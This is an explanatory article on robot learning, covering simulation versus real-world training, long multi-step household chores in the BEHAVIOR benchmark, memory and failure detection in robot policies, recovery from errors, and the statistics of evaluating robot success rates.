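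The benefit of simulated data is also limited. With 150 real demonstrations, Wei and colleagues' policy already succeeded in all 20 attempts, so simulated data could not improve the result. When they repeated the study with a second simulator in place of the real world, adding simulated data helped up to a point and then stopped helping. More accurate physics raised performance, but perfectly matched images lowered it. The two environments required slightly different pushes, and identical images no longer indicated which environment the policy was in. Giving the policy a label for the environment improved its performance. The camera result is consistent with this, because a misplaced camera changes where the object appears and therefore which movement goes with an image.

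Mixing real and simulated data is not always the best choice. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk and handle objects. On one task, policies trained on 100 real demonstrations and either 400 or 800 simulated ones did worse than a policy trained only in simulation. The study suggests that remaining visual differences between the real and simulated data may have limited the performance of the policies trained on both.

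Developers of larger models use simulated data too. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) includes simulated examples without images, which train the model to predict actions from words alone.

### Why walking came first

Figure trained a humanoid to walk in simulation and transferred the policy to real robots "with no tweaks or changes", according to *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026). Lee quotes the robotics executive Brian Machado, who explains that this works because "the floor doesn't do anything". To simulate walking, developers need an accurate model of one robot, which its makers can measure, and a floor that doesn't move. To simulate hammering, they also need to model the forces between the hand, the hammer and the nail. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand that learned by trial and error alone ended up holding the hammer awkwardly.

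Walking also has a simple reward. A basic version is

$$r = -\left\| v - v^* \right\|^2 - c\,\left\| \tau \right\|^2,$$

with a large penalty for falling. Here $v$ is the robot's velocity, $v^*$ the velocity it should have, $\tau$ the motor torques and $c$ a small constant. The same formula works on grass and on stairs. OpenAI's reward for the cube was also easy to calculate: progress towards the target position, plus 5 points for reaching it and minus 20 for dropping the cube. No such measure exists for how well a shirt is folded, so a developer has to invent one, and then another for the next task.

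Position errors also matter less in walking than in tasks such as inserting a plug. A plug that is 0.6 millimetres off does not go in, whereas a foot that lands two centimetres from its intended spot usually still supports the robot, and the next step can correct the error.

Many walking policies also avoid the problem of simulated images because they use no cameras. In a common method described in Stanford course slides (2026), a "teacher" policy trains in simulation with exact information about the terrain, friction and disturbances. A "student" then learns to produce the same actions from recent joint angles and motion-sensor readings, which are available on the real robot. Shi's *From Sim2Real 1.0 to 4.0 for Humanoid Whole Body Control* extends the method to whole-body movement. The teacher learns to imitate more than 10,000 recorded human motions, and the researchers discard those that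 the robot's body cannot perform.

Nikita Rudin, who runs Flexion Robotics, says in TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026) that walking is far from solved and that adding cameras makes the transfer from simulation to the real world considerably harder.

### Where should robots practise next?

The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robot models will develop as language models did. Language models first learned to imitate huge amounts of text, which made them broadly capable but often confidently wrong. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then made them more reliable. For robots, Vedder expects large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in conventional simulators built from real scenes. People can't correct a robot by hand on every new task, so in Vedder's view imitation and corrections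 alone will never be enough.

As evidence for the first stage, Vedder cites GPT-6 Astra's ability to control robots on basic tasks without further training, and attributes it to pretraining on recordings of people and remotely operated robots. The second stage rests mostly on the comparison with language models. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) comes closest to testing it. A VLA first learns from real and simulated demonstrations, then practises in simulation with the loss

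$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{sim}}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}.$$

The second term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps training the policy on real demonstrations so that it does not lose its ability to control the real robot. The study reports that the method succeeds more often in the real world than ordinary mixed training, handles unfamiliar variations better and needs less real data.

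Lee's argument is the main objection to the comparison. Mathematics and programming have exact rules, so a model can practise in nearly the same conditions where people will use it. Nobody can yet simulate a rope or a half-full glass of wine accurately enough to train a robot to handle it. Vedder's plan is therefore more convincing for rigid objects than for laundry or liquids.

Some researchers want to replace hand-built simulators with learned world models, which generate video of what would happen after each action. The Princeton IROM Lab is betting that such models can reproduce physical contact that hand-built simulators get wrong, and that they will improve with more data. The essay *learned sims* compares hand-built simulators to computer vision before deep learning, when engineers also tried to write the rules themselves.

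So far this case, too, rests more on analogy than on measured gains in robot performance. Learned models need recordings that include the robot's actions, and such recordings are scarce. The models also have short memories. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Vincent Sitzmann calls this the "goldfish problem": in a generated Minecraft world, a mountain may disappear when the player looks away. A pen behind the gripper could vanish too, and a policy could learn to exploit the error just as it exploits a faulty contact rule.

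A third group would rather have robots practise in the real world. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep learning from its own experience. Physical Intelligence has the strongest direct evidence for real practice, because π\*0.6 improved at real laundry and espresso tasks. Its 1,200 attempts at the collar-up T-shirt took at most 67 hours of robot time, compared with the 13,000 simulated years OpenAI's robot hand spent on the Rubik's cube. But π\*0.6 started from a large pretrained model, while the hand learned from scratch. People also had to judge π\*0.6's attempts and reset the scenes. They would have to do that work again for each new task, whereas a good simulation can run again for little more than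 the price of computing.

UT Austin's *Simulation Distillation* combines parts of all three approaches. It first trains a world model in a conventional simulator, then uses real data to help the robot adapt. The method avoids retraining the policy directly on a small amount of real experience, which can make the policy worse.

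## Tasks with many steps: memory, checking and recovery

A robot can practise a movement until it nearly always works and still fail at a chore that needs 20 such movements. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the robot completes a chore of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. For 20 steps, its chance of finishing is 36% when each step succeeds 95% of the time and 82% when each succeeds 99%.

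A robot that notices its failures can do much better. Let $c$ be the share of failures that the robot both notices and can still reverse, and suppose it then tries the step once more with the same chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $c = 1$, the robot completes the 20-step chore 95% of the time. If it can notice and reverse only 60% of its failures, the success rate falls to about 65%.

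These figures assume that the steps are independent, which they rarely are. Difficulty tends to cluster. If a robot succeeds at 99% of steps in half of all homes and 91% in the other half, its average is still 95%, but it completes 48% of its 20-step chores instead of 36%. Later steps can also undo earlier ones, as when the gripper puts a tenth can in a box and knocks out the third. A 20-step chore has 190 pairs of earlier and later steps. If the later step in each pair has a 0.1% chance of undoing the earlier one, a robot that never fails a step still ends with everything in place only 83% of the time.

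A step can also succeed in a way that makes a later one fail. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that recovers a lost grasp but holds the object at an angle that prevents it from putting the object down properly. To distinguish such problems from a lack of skill, *Behavior-Skill* (2026) restores a simulation to a point partway through a demonstration and tests a single skill from there. If the policy succeeds from the demonstrator's state but fails from the state it reached itself, the earlier steps probably caused the failure.

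### A hundred household chores

The best-known test of long chores is BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 simulated household activities. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* used 100 of them, set in seven house-sized scenes, and supplied 20,000 demonstrations totaling about 1,950 hours. The robot has a wheeled base, two arms and three cameras. Its tasks include putting away groceries, chopping an onion and clearing food from a table into the fridge. People took just under six minutes per task on average, and the robot gets 1.5 times the human average for each task.

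The ranking uses the Q-score, the share of a task's goal conditions that hold at the end:

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j,$$

where $g_j$ is 1 if condition $j$ holds and 0 if it doesn't. A robot that puts three appliances in a cabinet but leaves the door open scores 0.75. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* explains that partial credit gives a smoother comparison than success or failure alone. The challenge also reports how often a robot meets every condition.

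The table gives the results on hidden test scenes that He, Ye and colleagues (2026) list in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*. Their own team, IF1001, came second with a world-action model.

| Team | Year and place | Average Q-score | Attempts fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 2025, first | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| The North Star | 2026, first | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 | 2026, second | 0.615 | 41.2% |
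| Cyber | 2026, third | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | 2026, fourth | 0.498 | 32.0% |

The 2025 challenge had only 50 tasks, but easier new tasks do not explain the improvement. On the original 50, IF1001 still completed 38% of attempts in its own tests, and the time limit had become stricter. If every task had 20 equally reliable steps, the winners' results would correspond to about 90% success per step in 2025 and 96% in 2026. (GPT-6 Astra completed 37% of the tasks in a separate test with one attempt at each.)

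Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In 30 attempts at each, IF1001's robot always succeeded at picking up trash and never at cleaning a trumpet. It averaged a Q-score of 0.89 at putting away toys but finished the job only 43% of the time. At another task, picking up toys, it averaged 0.45 and never finished.

He and colleagues also took the best result for each test scene from all their past runs, which raised full completion to 79.5%. They see this as a sign of the model's potential. But three independent attempts, each with a 41% chance of success, would produce at least one success just as often, so the figure may mostly reflect luck.

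### What the final state leaves out

A robot can drop a plate, pick it up, put it in the cabinet and get full credit. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, examined what such scoring misses in the two best policies of 2025, from the Robot Learning Collective and Nvidia's Comet team. They changed the score so that a goal condition counts only if the robot also handled the object safely:

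$$sQ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j\,p_j\,h_j.$$

$p_j$ becomes 0 if an object such as a kettle ends up tilted by more than 30 degrees, and $h_j$ becomes 0 if the robot drops or mishandles a fragile or otherwise critical object. In the cabinet example, dropping one appliance lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.50.

Over 20 tasks, this reduced the Robot Learning Collective's average score from 0.256 to 0.239 and Comet's from 0.192 to 0.173. The reductions are small partly because the policies often failed before they could damage anything. On the task of rearranging kitchen appliances, Comet's score fell from 0.200 to 0.050. Each policy averaged about 0.9 safety violations per attempt, including ones involving supporting objects such as chopping boards.

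A second version of the score also gives credit when supporting objects stay where they were. This version is harder to interpret because a robot can earn points by doing nothing. The Robot Learning Collective's policy scored 0.389 on the cabbage-cooking task even though it met none of the original goals.

Rasouli and colleagues also had eight robotics experts watch 500 recordings of the winning policy. Failed grasps affected the most tasks, often because the robot had to slide a book or another flat object to the edge of a table before picking it up. The robot also hit furniture and containers it was not handling. Some errors concerned the chore as a whole. The robot picked up an object in each hand before opening the cabinet, which left no hand free for the door. It also mixed up different chores, putting a shoe in the fridge and a chicken on the shoe rack.

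The winning team, the Robot Learning Collective, gave a similar account after labelling the failures in 15 of the 50 tasks. Its report, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), lists clumsy grasping and releasing as the main cause, followed by steps in the wrong order and odd behaviour in unfamiliar states. The tasks at which the team never succeeded usually contained one very precise movement, or a sequence slightly beyond what the model could follow. The team did not find long tasks impossible in general.

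The team also concluded that it had stopped training too early. For 2026, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues trained a single model for longer (*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, 2026). Its Q-score on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, a much smaller gain than the difference between the two years' winning scores.

### Losing track of the chore

Suppose the chore is to put three cans in the fridge and close the door. The closed fridge looks the same before the first can goes in and after the last. The task is therefore partially observable, and a policy without memory may open the fridge again after finishing or stop before it has started. The policy needs some record $m_t$ of what has happened:

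$$\pi(a_t \mid o_t, m_t, i), \qquad m_t = f(m_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The function $f$ updates the record with each new observation. The record can be a few past images, the number of the current stage, written notes or a bank of internal features.

*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, by a member of a team that scored 1.78% in 2025, describes what happens without a memory. The robot carried a box to the garage and left without putting it down. Halfway through a doorway, it sometimes tried to open the door again and collided with it. The policy then used temporal ensembling, with a new prediction at every step. When the team let the robot execute 50 actions before predicting again, success at navigation rose from about 30% to 100%. A chunk of actions like this acts as a memory of a decision until the chunk ends, but it can't record progress through the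 task, such as how many cans are already in the fridge.

He and colleagues divide each task into 5 to 15 stages and give their policy an estimated stage number, along with two images from one and two seconds earlier. A separate network estimates the stage from recent images, and a voting rule keeps the number stable. The number goes up if two of the last three estimates are for the next stage, and goes down only if all three are for the previous one. Full completion was 26.9% with this method, up from 25.2% with a stage number based only on elapsed time.

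That small gain may understate the value of tracking progress, because the stages were crude. He and colleagues divided each demonstration into stages of equal duration, a method they took from the 2025 winners. Larchenko and colleagues later checked this method against the labelled steps in the demonstrations, found that on average only half of the images in a stage belonged to its most common step, and switched to stages based on the actual steps. In a test on 24 tasks, He and colleagues also tried setting the stage by the skill in progress, such as opening a door, and full completion rose from 52.5% to 56.3%.

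More information about the past can also give the policy a shortcut. The low-scoring team's policy learned to use the joint positions to continue whatever movement was under way. Its errors on recorded data were small, but it couldn't start a movement and mostly jittered in place. The team hid the joint positions in up to 60% of training examples, which forced the policy to use the images.

### Does the stored memory guide the decision?

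A policy with memory may do better than one without it for reasons unrelated to what it remembers, such as the memory module's added computation. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) uses the example of a robot that takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. Any change to the memory's contents can disturb the arm's movement, so a slightly different movement after an edit does not show that the memory determines the choice of tray. If the memory does determine the choice, editing it to record the other tray should make the robot return the block there.

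Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, developed a set of such tests called IMEP. They ask whether memory raises success, whether the task requires it, whether changing the memory changes the outcome, and whether the effect depends on the relevant fact. The last question requires a comparison between two replacements: one record with the same fact and one with a different fact. If $\rho_{\text{same}}$ and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ are the shares of attempts whose outcome changes, the effect of the fact itself is

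$$\theta = \rho_{\text{diff}} - \rho_{\text{same}}.$$

They applied this to a simulated task in which the robot has to remember a colour, using 388 matched pairs of attempts.

| Change to the stored record | Attempts with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0% |
| Smallest possible change to the stored numbers | 11.9% |
| Different record, same fact | 13.1% |
| Different record, different fact | 14.2% |

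A change too small to carry any meaning altered almost as many outcomes as replacing the fact with a wrong one. Most of these changes cancelled out in the success rate. In the version with three colours, the wrong fact turned 19 successes into failures and 12 failures into successes, so the success rate fell by only 3.6 percentage points.

These results do not rule out that the policy could use its memory. It performed close to chance on this task, and it saw the colour again in the second attempt, so it had little need to remember it. In another test, a trained memory module lowered success from 18.4% to 10.2%.

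Luo and colleagues built ChainBench to test robots on tasks that require memory. The robot sees which of two drawers holds an object, then goes through other episodes in the same scene. It must then choose between the two closed drawers, and the π0.5 model carries out the movement. Without memory, the system chose correctly in 53.0% of 202 trials and completed the task in 39.1%. With memory, it always chose correctly and completed the task in 74.3% of trials.

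Without memory, the robot chose correctly 53.0% of the time, and a correct choice led to success 74.3% of the time, which gives an overall success rate of about 39% ($0.530 \times 0.743$). Better memory can't raise the 74.3%, because the remaining failures come from the movement. In a separate test of 401 decisions, replacing the stored fact with a different one changed every decision, while replacing it with the same fact changed none. But a simple scripted lookup made these choices from prepared records, so the experiment shows that a correct memory is valuable, but not whether a learned policy can write and use one itself.

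### Noticing that a step has failed

A robot can retry a failed step only if something detects the failure. Many developers give a vision-language model the instruction and a recording of the attempt, then ask it whether the attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 12 with real robots and two simulated. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, whereas most earlier tests used failures that researchers staged or edited in.

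The measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that a detector catches and the share of successes that it accepts. Guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. On tasks that involved assembling tightly fitting parts, no model exceeded 0.60. The models did well when an object had visibly moved to the wrong place and poorly when the outcome depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to report success, and longer reasoning did not correct this.

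Five of the 13 detectors were specially trained to judge robot failures, but all five did worse than the models they started from and worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Cropping the image to the part that shows the outcome helped more, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797. All the models tested predate GPT-6 Astra, so current ones may do better.

A failure detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 is of limited help in a long chore. At 95% success per step, a 20-step chore contains on average one failure and 19 successes. A detector that correctly identifies 77% of failures and 77% of successes would raise more than four false alarms per chore. One that catches 60% of failures and accepts 94% of successes has the same balanced accuracy but raises only about one false alarm. Even if every failure this second detector catches is reversible, the robot completes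 only 65% of chores, as calculated earlier. False alarms can also cause failures, because repeating a finished step can undo it.

### Warning signs during the movement

A video of the finished attempt comes too late to prevent a spill. Other detectors monitor the policy while it is working. Navasardyan and colleagues describe several from 2025 and 2026. FIPER measures how much the policy's possible action chunks differ from one another and whether its internal features look unfamiliar. VLA-FAIL compares successive chunks and calculates how far the activations in the last layer, $h$, are from their usual values:

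$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ describes the normal variation around it. Foresight monitors the internal state of a world model that predicts the results of actions. GUARD removes parts of what the policy has stored about the images and the instruction, to estimate how much the action depends on them.

In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla looked for signs of failure inside π0.5 on LIBERO tasks. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the direction of movement and the gripper's state from the model's activations. The direction probe's confidence was the strongest sign of whether an attempt would fail. Patterns in the model's attention to the images also helped, while the gripper probe was less informative. Their features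 summarise a whole attempt, so the result does not show how early a robot could have been warned.

Most of these monitors need a threshold for raising an alarm. Developers often set it by *conformal prediction*, using only successful attempts. They record the highest warning score in each of $n$ successes, sort these scores and take the one in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold. With 99 successes and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 95th score from the bottom. At most 5% of new successful attempts should then trigger an alarm, provided that they resemble the earlier ones. The method doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. It also loses its guarantee in a new kitchen, where the robot is more likely to need the monitor. Clutter, different lighting, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions all make detectors based on internal activations less accurate.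 SAFECAST, from 2026, recovers some of that accuracy by training on examples with such changes.

### Why trying again often fails

After a failure, a policy may repeat the movement that caused it. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* measured this with a real robot making pour-over coffee, a task of about four minutes. When the robot failed at either of two steps with the coffee filter, retrying with the same policy succeeded in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Adding a module that adjusted the movement based on what the robot had just done raised these figures to 94 and 82.

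The success rate of retries matters over a whole chore. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time on the first try would complete 20 steps in about 36% of attempts without retries. If it notices every failure and retries once, it completes them in about 42% of attempts when retries work 14% of the time, and in about 94% when retries work 94% of the time.

In simulation, the study's complete recovery system raised the full-completion rate on the public BEHAVIOR tasks from 40.6% to 45.4%, with a Q-score of 0.641. Anyverse's entry, which used a method of the same name, scored 0.498 on the hidden test. The entry may have been an earlier version, or the system may have been tuned to the public tasks.

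The Robot Learning Collective's 2025 policy often missed an object, closed its gripper and did not try again, because no demonstration showed someone reopening an empty gripper. The team added a rule that opens the gripper whenever it has closed completely, which usually means it is empty. The robot then recovered much more reliably. The rule needs exceptions, because a robot may close its gripper to press a button. In 2026, Larchenko and colleagues kept grasping and pressing in separate stages so that the software could distinguish them.

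Some robots also recovered from mistakes without a rule for doing so. A policy trained on all 50 tasks used skills from one task to pick up objects it had dropped in another. Policies trained on a single task never did this. After training on 22 tasks, the low-scoring team's robot backed up and retried failed grasps.

Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, produce recovery examples automatically in a simulator:

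1. A motion planner completes a task by moving the arm through a series of poses, $A \to B \to C \to D$.
2. The software changes one pose, rotates the gripper or makes the arm pause, and keeps the attempt if the task then fails.
3. It chooses a pose $P_d$ on the faulty path and a pose $P_c$ on the correct one. The difference between them is a possible correction.
4. It replays the task as $A \to P_d \to P_c \to B \to C \to D$ and saves the correction only if the task now succeeds.

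This produced about 131,000 corrections for picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on these corrections and on successful attempts. On new arrangements of the same tasks, the model distinguished failures from successes 91% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. When it monitored three VLAs and supplied corrections, it improved their performance by up to 22.6% on average.

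The detection score may not hold on recordings from different sources, because other specialised detectors lost their advantage on such recordings in FailBench. The corrections are more useful than written advice such as "move left", since they specify how far to move and have worked at least once. But every example starts from an error that one adjustment can repair.

### Errors that cannot be undone

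Recovery depends on what the failed attempt did to the scene:

| Result of the error | Example | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has moved | The gripper closes beside a can | Open the gripper and approach differently |
| An object has moved but is within reach | The can has fallen over | Pick it up from its new position |
| An earlier step has come undone | The fridge door has swung open | Return to that step |
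| An object is out of reach | The can has rolled under a cupboard | Ask a person for help |
| Something has broken or spilled | A plate is in pieces | Stop and prevent further damage |

The 2025 winners' report labels the last two kinds of failure separately. Failed grasps sometimes left an object out of the robot's reach, and sometimes the robot made such a mess that it could not complete the task.

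Such errors limit what retries can achieve. Suppose the robot notices every failure and has unlimited time. If an attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$ and does irreversible damage with probability $h$, the robot eventually completes the step with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+h}.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $h = 0.01$, it completes 20 steps 81% of the time, even with unlimited retries. A robot that fails more often but causes damage less often, with $p = 0.90$ and $h = 0.002$, completes them 96% of the time. When a robot can retry freely, avoiding damage can therefore matter more than succeeding at the first attempt.

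BEHAVIOR gives developers little reason to make that trade. Retries use up the limited time, and the simulator treats most objects as rigid. A dropped plate that might break in a real kitchen therefore usually stays whole, and the robot can still put it away for full credit.

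## Measuring success in test trials

A success rate depends on the rules of the test as well as on the room and the objects. Before the first trial, testers must set the start positions, the time limit, the number of retries, what help people may give, what counts as success and who judges it.

Suppose a robot makes 20 attempts to put a pen in a holder. In 11, it succeeds with its first grasp in under 30 seconds, and in three, it needs a second grasp but still finishes in time. Two more attempts succeed after 45 seconds. In a different attempt, a person pushes the pen back within reach, and in another, the pen is in the holder but the holder has fallen over. The last two attempts fail completely.

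| Rules | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds, any number of grasps, no help, holder upright | 14 | 70% |
| The same, but only one grasp | 11 | 55% |
| The same as the top row, but 60 seconds | 16 | 80% |
| The same as the top row, but a person may move the pen once | 15 | 75% |
| The same as the top row, but the holder may fall over | 15 | 75% |
| 60 seconds, any number of grasps, help allowed, holder may fall over | 18 | 90% |

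The time limit had a similar effect in a study from the Toyota Research Institute, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). Policies turned a mug the right way up more often on the real robot than in simulation. The simulator stopped each attempt at a fixed time, while an operator decided when to stop the real robot. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real recordings, the success rate fell to a level similar to that in simulation.

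Start positions can matter more than the choice of policy. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two shirt-folding policies from the same five starting arrangements, five times each. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of attempts. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so a test that gave one policy more of the easy starts could have shown a large difference that came only from the starts. After the laboratory was reorganised, the researchers retested the 72% policy from four of the arrangements. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from those four but now failed all eight, including four from arrangements where it had never failed before.

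When a robot poured ice into a sink, hesitated and then put the cup down so that it tipped over, two of these researchers judged the attempt a failure and one judged it a success. They recommend writing a detailed criterion in advance and having someone other than its author apply it. People can be fairly consistent when they answer written questions. In the Toyota study, a separate group rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of them. Automatic judges are much less reliable, as the FailBench results showed.

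### How many trials are enough

Even with fixed rules, a small number of trials gives only a rough estimate. If a policy succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts, its observed success rate is 95%, but its true rate $p$, the one it would show over endless trials under the same conditions, could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range for $p$. Its lower end is the value at which 19 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

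$$20\,p^{19}(1-p) + p^{20} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.751.$$

At the upper end, 19 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, so $1 - p^{20} = 0.025$ and $p \approx 0.999$. The policy may therefore fail one time in four or one time in a thousand. More trials narrow the range slowly:

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 75.1–99.9% |
| 95 of 100 | 88.7–98.4% |
| 190 of 200 | 91.0–97.6% |
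| 950 of 1,000 | 93.5–96.3% |

A comparison needs more trials because both success rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each policy needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. For 80% and 90%, this is $7.84 \times 0.25 / 0.01 = 196$, or about 200 trials each. For 85% and 90%, it is about 680.

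Very low failure rates take the most trials to establish. If a policy fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $0.999^n$, which drops below 5% at about 3,000 trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. At two minutes per trial, that is 100 hours of testing. If one trial fails, the test needs about 4,700 trials in total.

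Few robotics papers come near these numbers. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, found that many tests on real robots use only 10 to 20 trials per task. Only 16.7% of the papers give confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty.

### Stopping a test early

Researchers often don't know in advance how large a difference to expect between two policies. They might run 20 trials, find no clear winner and add another 20. This invalidates an ordinary statistical test, because each look at the results is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. With five evenly spaced looks, the risk of declaring a difference between two equally good policies rises from 5% to about 14%.

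A *sequential test* lets researchers check the results repeatedly during testing. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP. Researchers using it choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false result. Before testing begins, software calculates which combinations of successes for the two policies would justify stopping after each pair of trials, one per policy. It spreads the risk over the whole test, so with a 5% risk and a maximum of 500 trials per policy, each pair can add 0.01 percentage points to the risk. The test can therefore end early when the difference between the policies is large and continue when it is small.

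The table shows four comparisons on real robots. Octo, like OpenVLA, is an open-source policy.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy or condition | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after short and long training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19–23 |
| Wiping up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8–13 |
| Octo putting a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects more and less often | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
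| Octo and OpenVLA putting a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

The last column shows ranges because the maximum was set to different values. The undecided tests do not show that the carrot policies were equally good. Snyder and colleagues calculate that confirming differences of this size would take up to 500 trials per policy.

All these calculations assume that the trials independently sample the conditions of interest. The towel test ran ten trials from each of five start positions. Its result is good evidence about those five positions, but weaker evidence about the rest of the table than 50 trials from 50 different positions would be.

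### The Toyota evaluation

The Toyota team designed its study around these problems. It asked whether a policy that first learns many tasks, which the team calls a *large behaviour model*, does better at one task than a policy trained on that task alone. The team trained such models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them, before and after further training on the test task, with single-task policies of the same design.

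The real tests worked as follows:

1. The evaluator set up one starting arrangement by matching the live camera image to a reference picture laid over it.
2. Software chose the order of the policies at random and did not tell the evaluator which one was running.
3. Each policy made one attempt, and the evaluator restored the same arrangement in between.
4. The evaluator answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple.
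5. After every policy had made its attempt, the evaluator moved to the next arrangement.

With this procedure, a change in the light during the afternoon affects all the policies about equally, and the evaluator can't favour the new model, even unconsciously. Each policy made 50 real attempts or 200 simulated ones per task and condition, totalling 1,800 real attempts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. The team aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, since two policies that nearly always succeed are hard to tell apart. It also tightened the threshold for each comparison when comparing several policies at once.

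Models trained on a broad range of tasks and then trained further on the test task did better overall than single-task policies. In simulation, they were clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when lighting, textures and camera positions changed. They also needed only a third to a fifth as much data from the test task to match a policy trained from scratch. In a real-world test of setting a breakfast table, a model trained further on 15% of the task's demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained on all of them. Without further training on the test task, the broadly trained models had no consistent advantage.

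Even with 50 attempts per policy, this study could miss fairly large effects. At success rates near 50%, the formula above gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points. The team also trained each model only once, so the intervals do not account for variation between training runs. After the tests, the team found that an error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. The error made only a small difference in simulation under normal conditions, but the team did not repeat the real tests because of their cost. The team warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". The study's own limited precision makes that warning hard to dismiss for papers with only 10 trials per task.

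### Progress, smoothness, contact and speed

Partial credit, as in BEHAVIOR's Q-score, can also show developers where a policy fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested three policies on flipping and serving a pancake. One succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but had trouble lifting it afterwards.

Partial credit can also shorten a test. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, a sequential test for scores between 0 and 1. It keeps a running measure of evidence, $X$, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

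$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\bigl[1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\bigr].$$

Here $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ are the scores of the new and old policies, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the software chooses from earlier results. The test ends in favour of the new policy when $X$ reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, $X$ is multiplied by 1.5 each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, so eight such results are enough if the opposite never happens.

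Five long real tasks in the Toyota study took 500 rollouts. The STEP test would have needed 376 using only success or failure, and the N-SCORE test 286 using partial credit. However, the two tests compare different things, because a policy can make more progress on average without finishing the task more often.

Other measures describe how the robot moves. SPARC, short for spectral arc length, measures smoothness from the frequencies in a movement's speed. More negative values mean a jerkier movement. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a robot push a bowl, one policy's values ranged from −2.72 to −11.13, and the attempts at both extremes succeeded. Software can also check a safety rule throughout an attempt. For the bowl, the rule was that the gripper must stay above a certain height whenever it touches something:

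$$\text{at every moment:}\quad \text{contact} > 100 \;\Rightarrow\; z > 0.25.$$

The contact reading is about 20 when nothing touches the gripper, and $z$ is the gripper's height. If the lowest $z$ during contact is 0.23, the attempt breaks the rule by 0.02, even if the bowl reaches its target. For a successful attempt, the same margin shows how close it came to breaking the rule.

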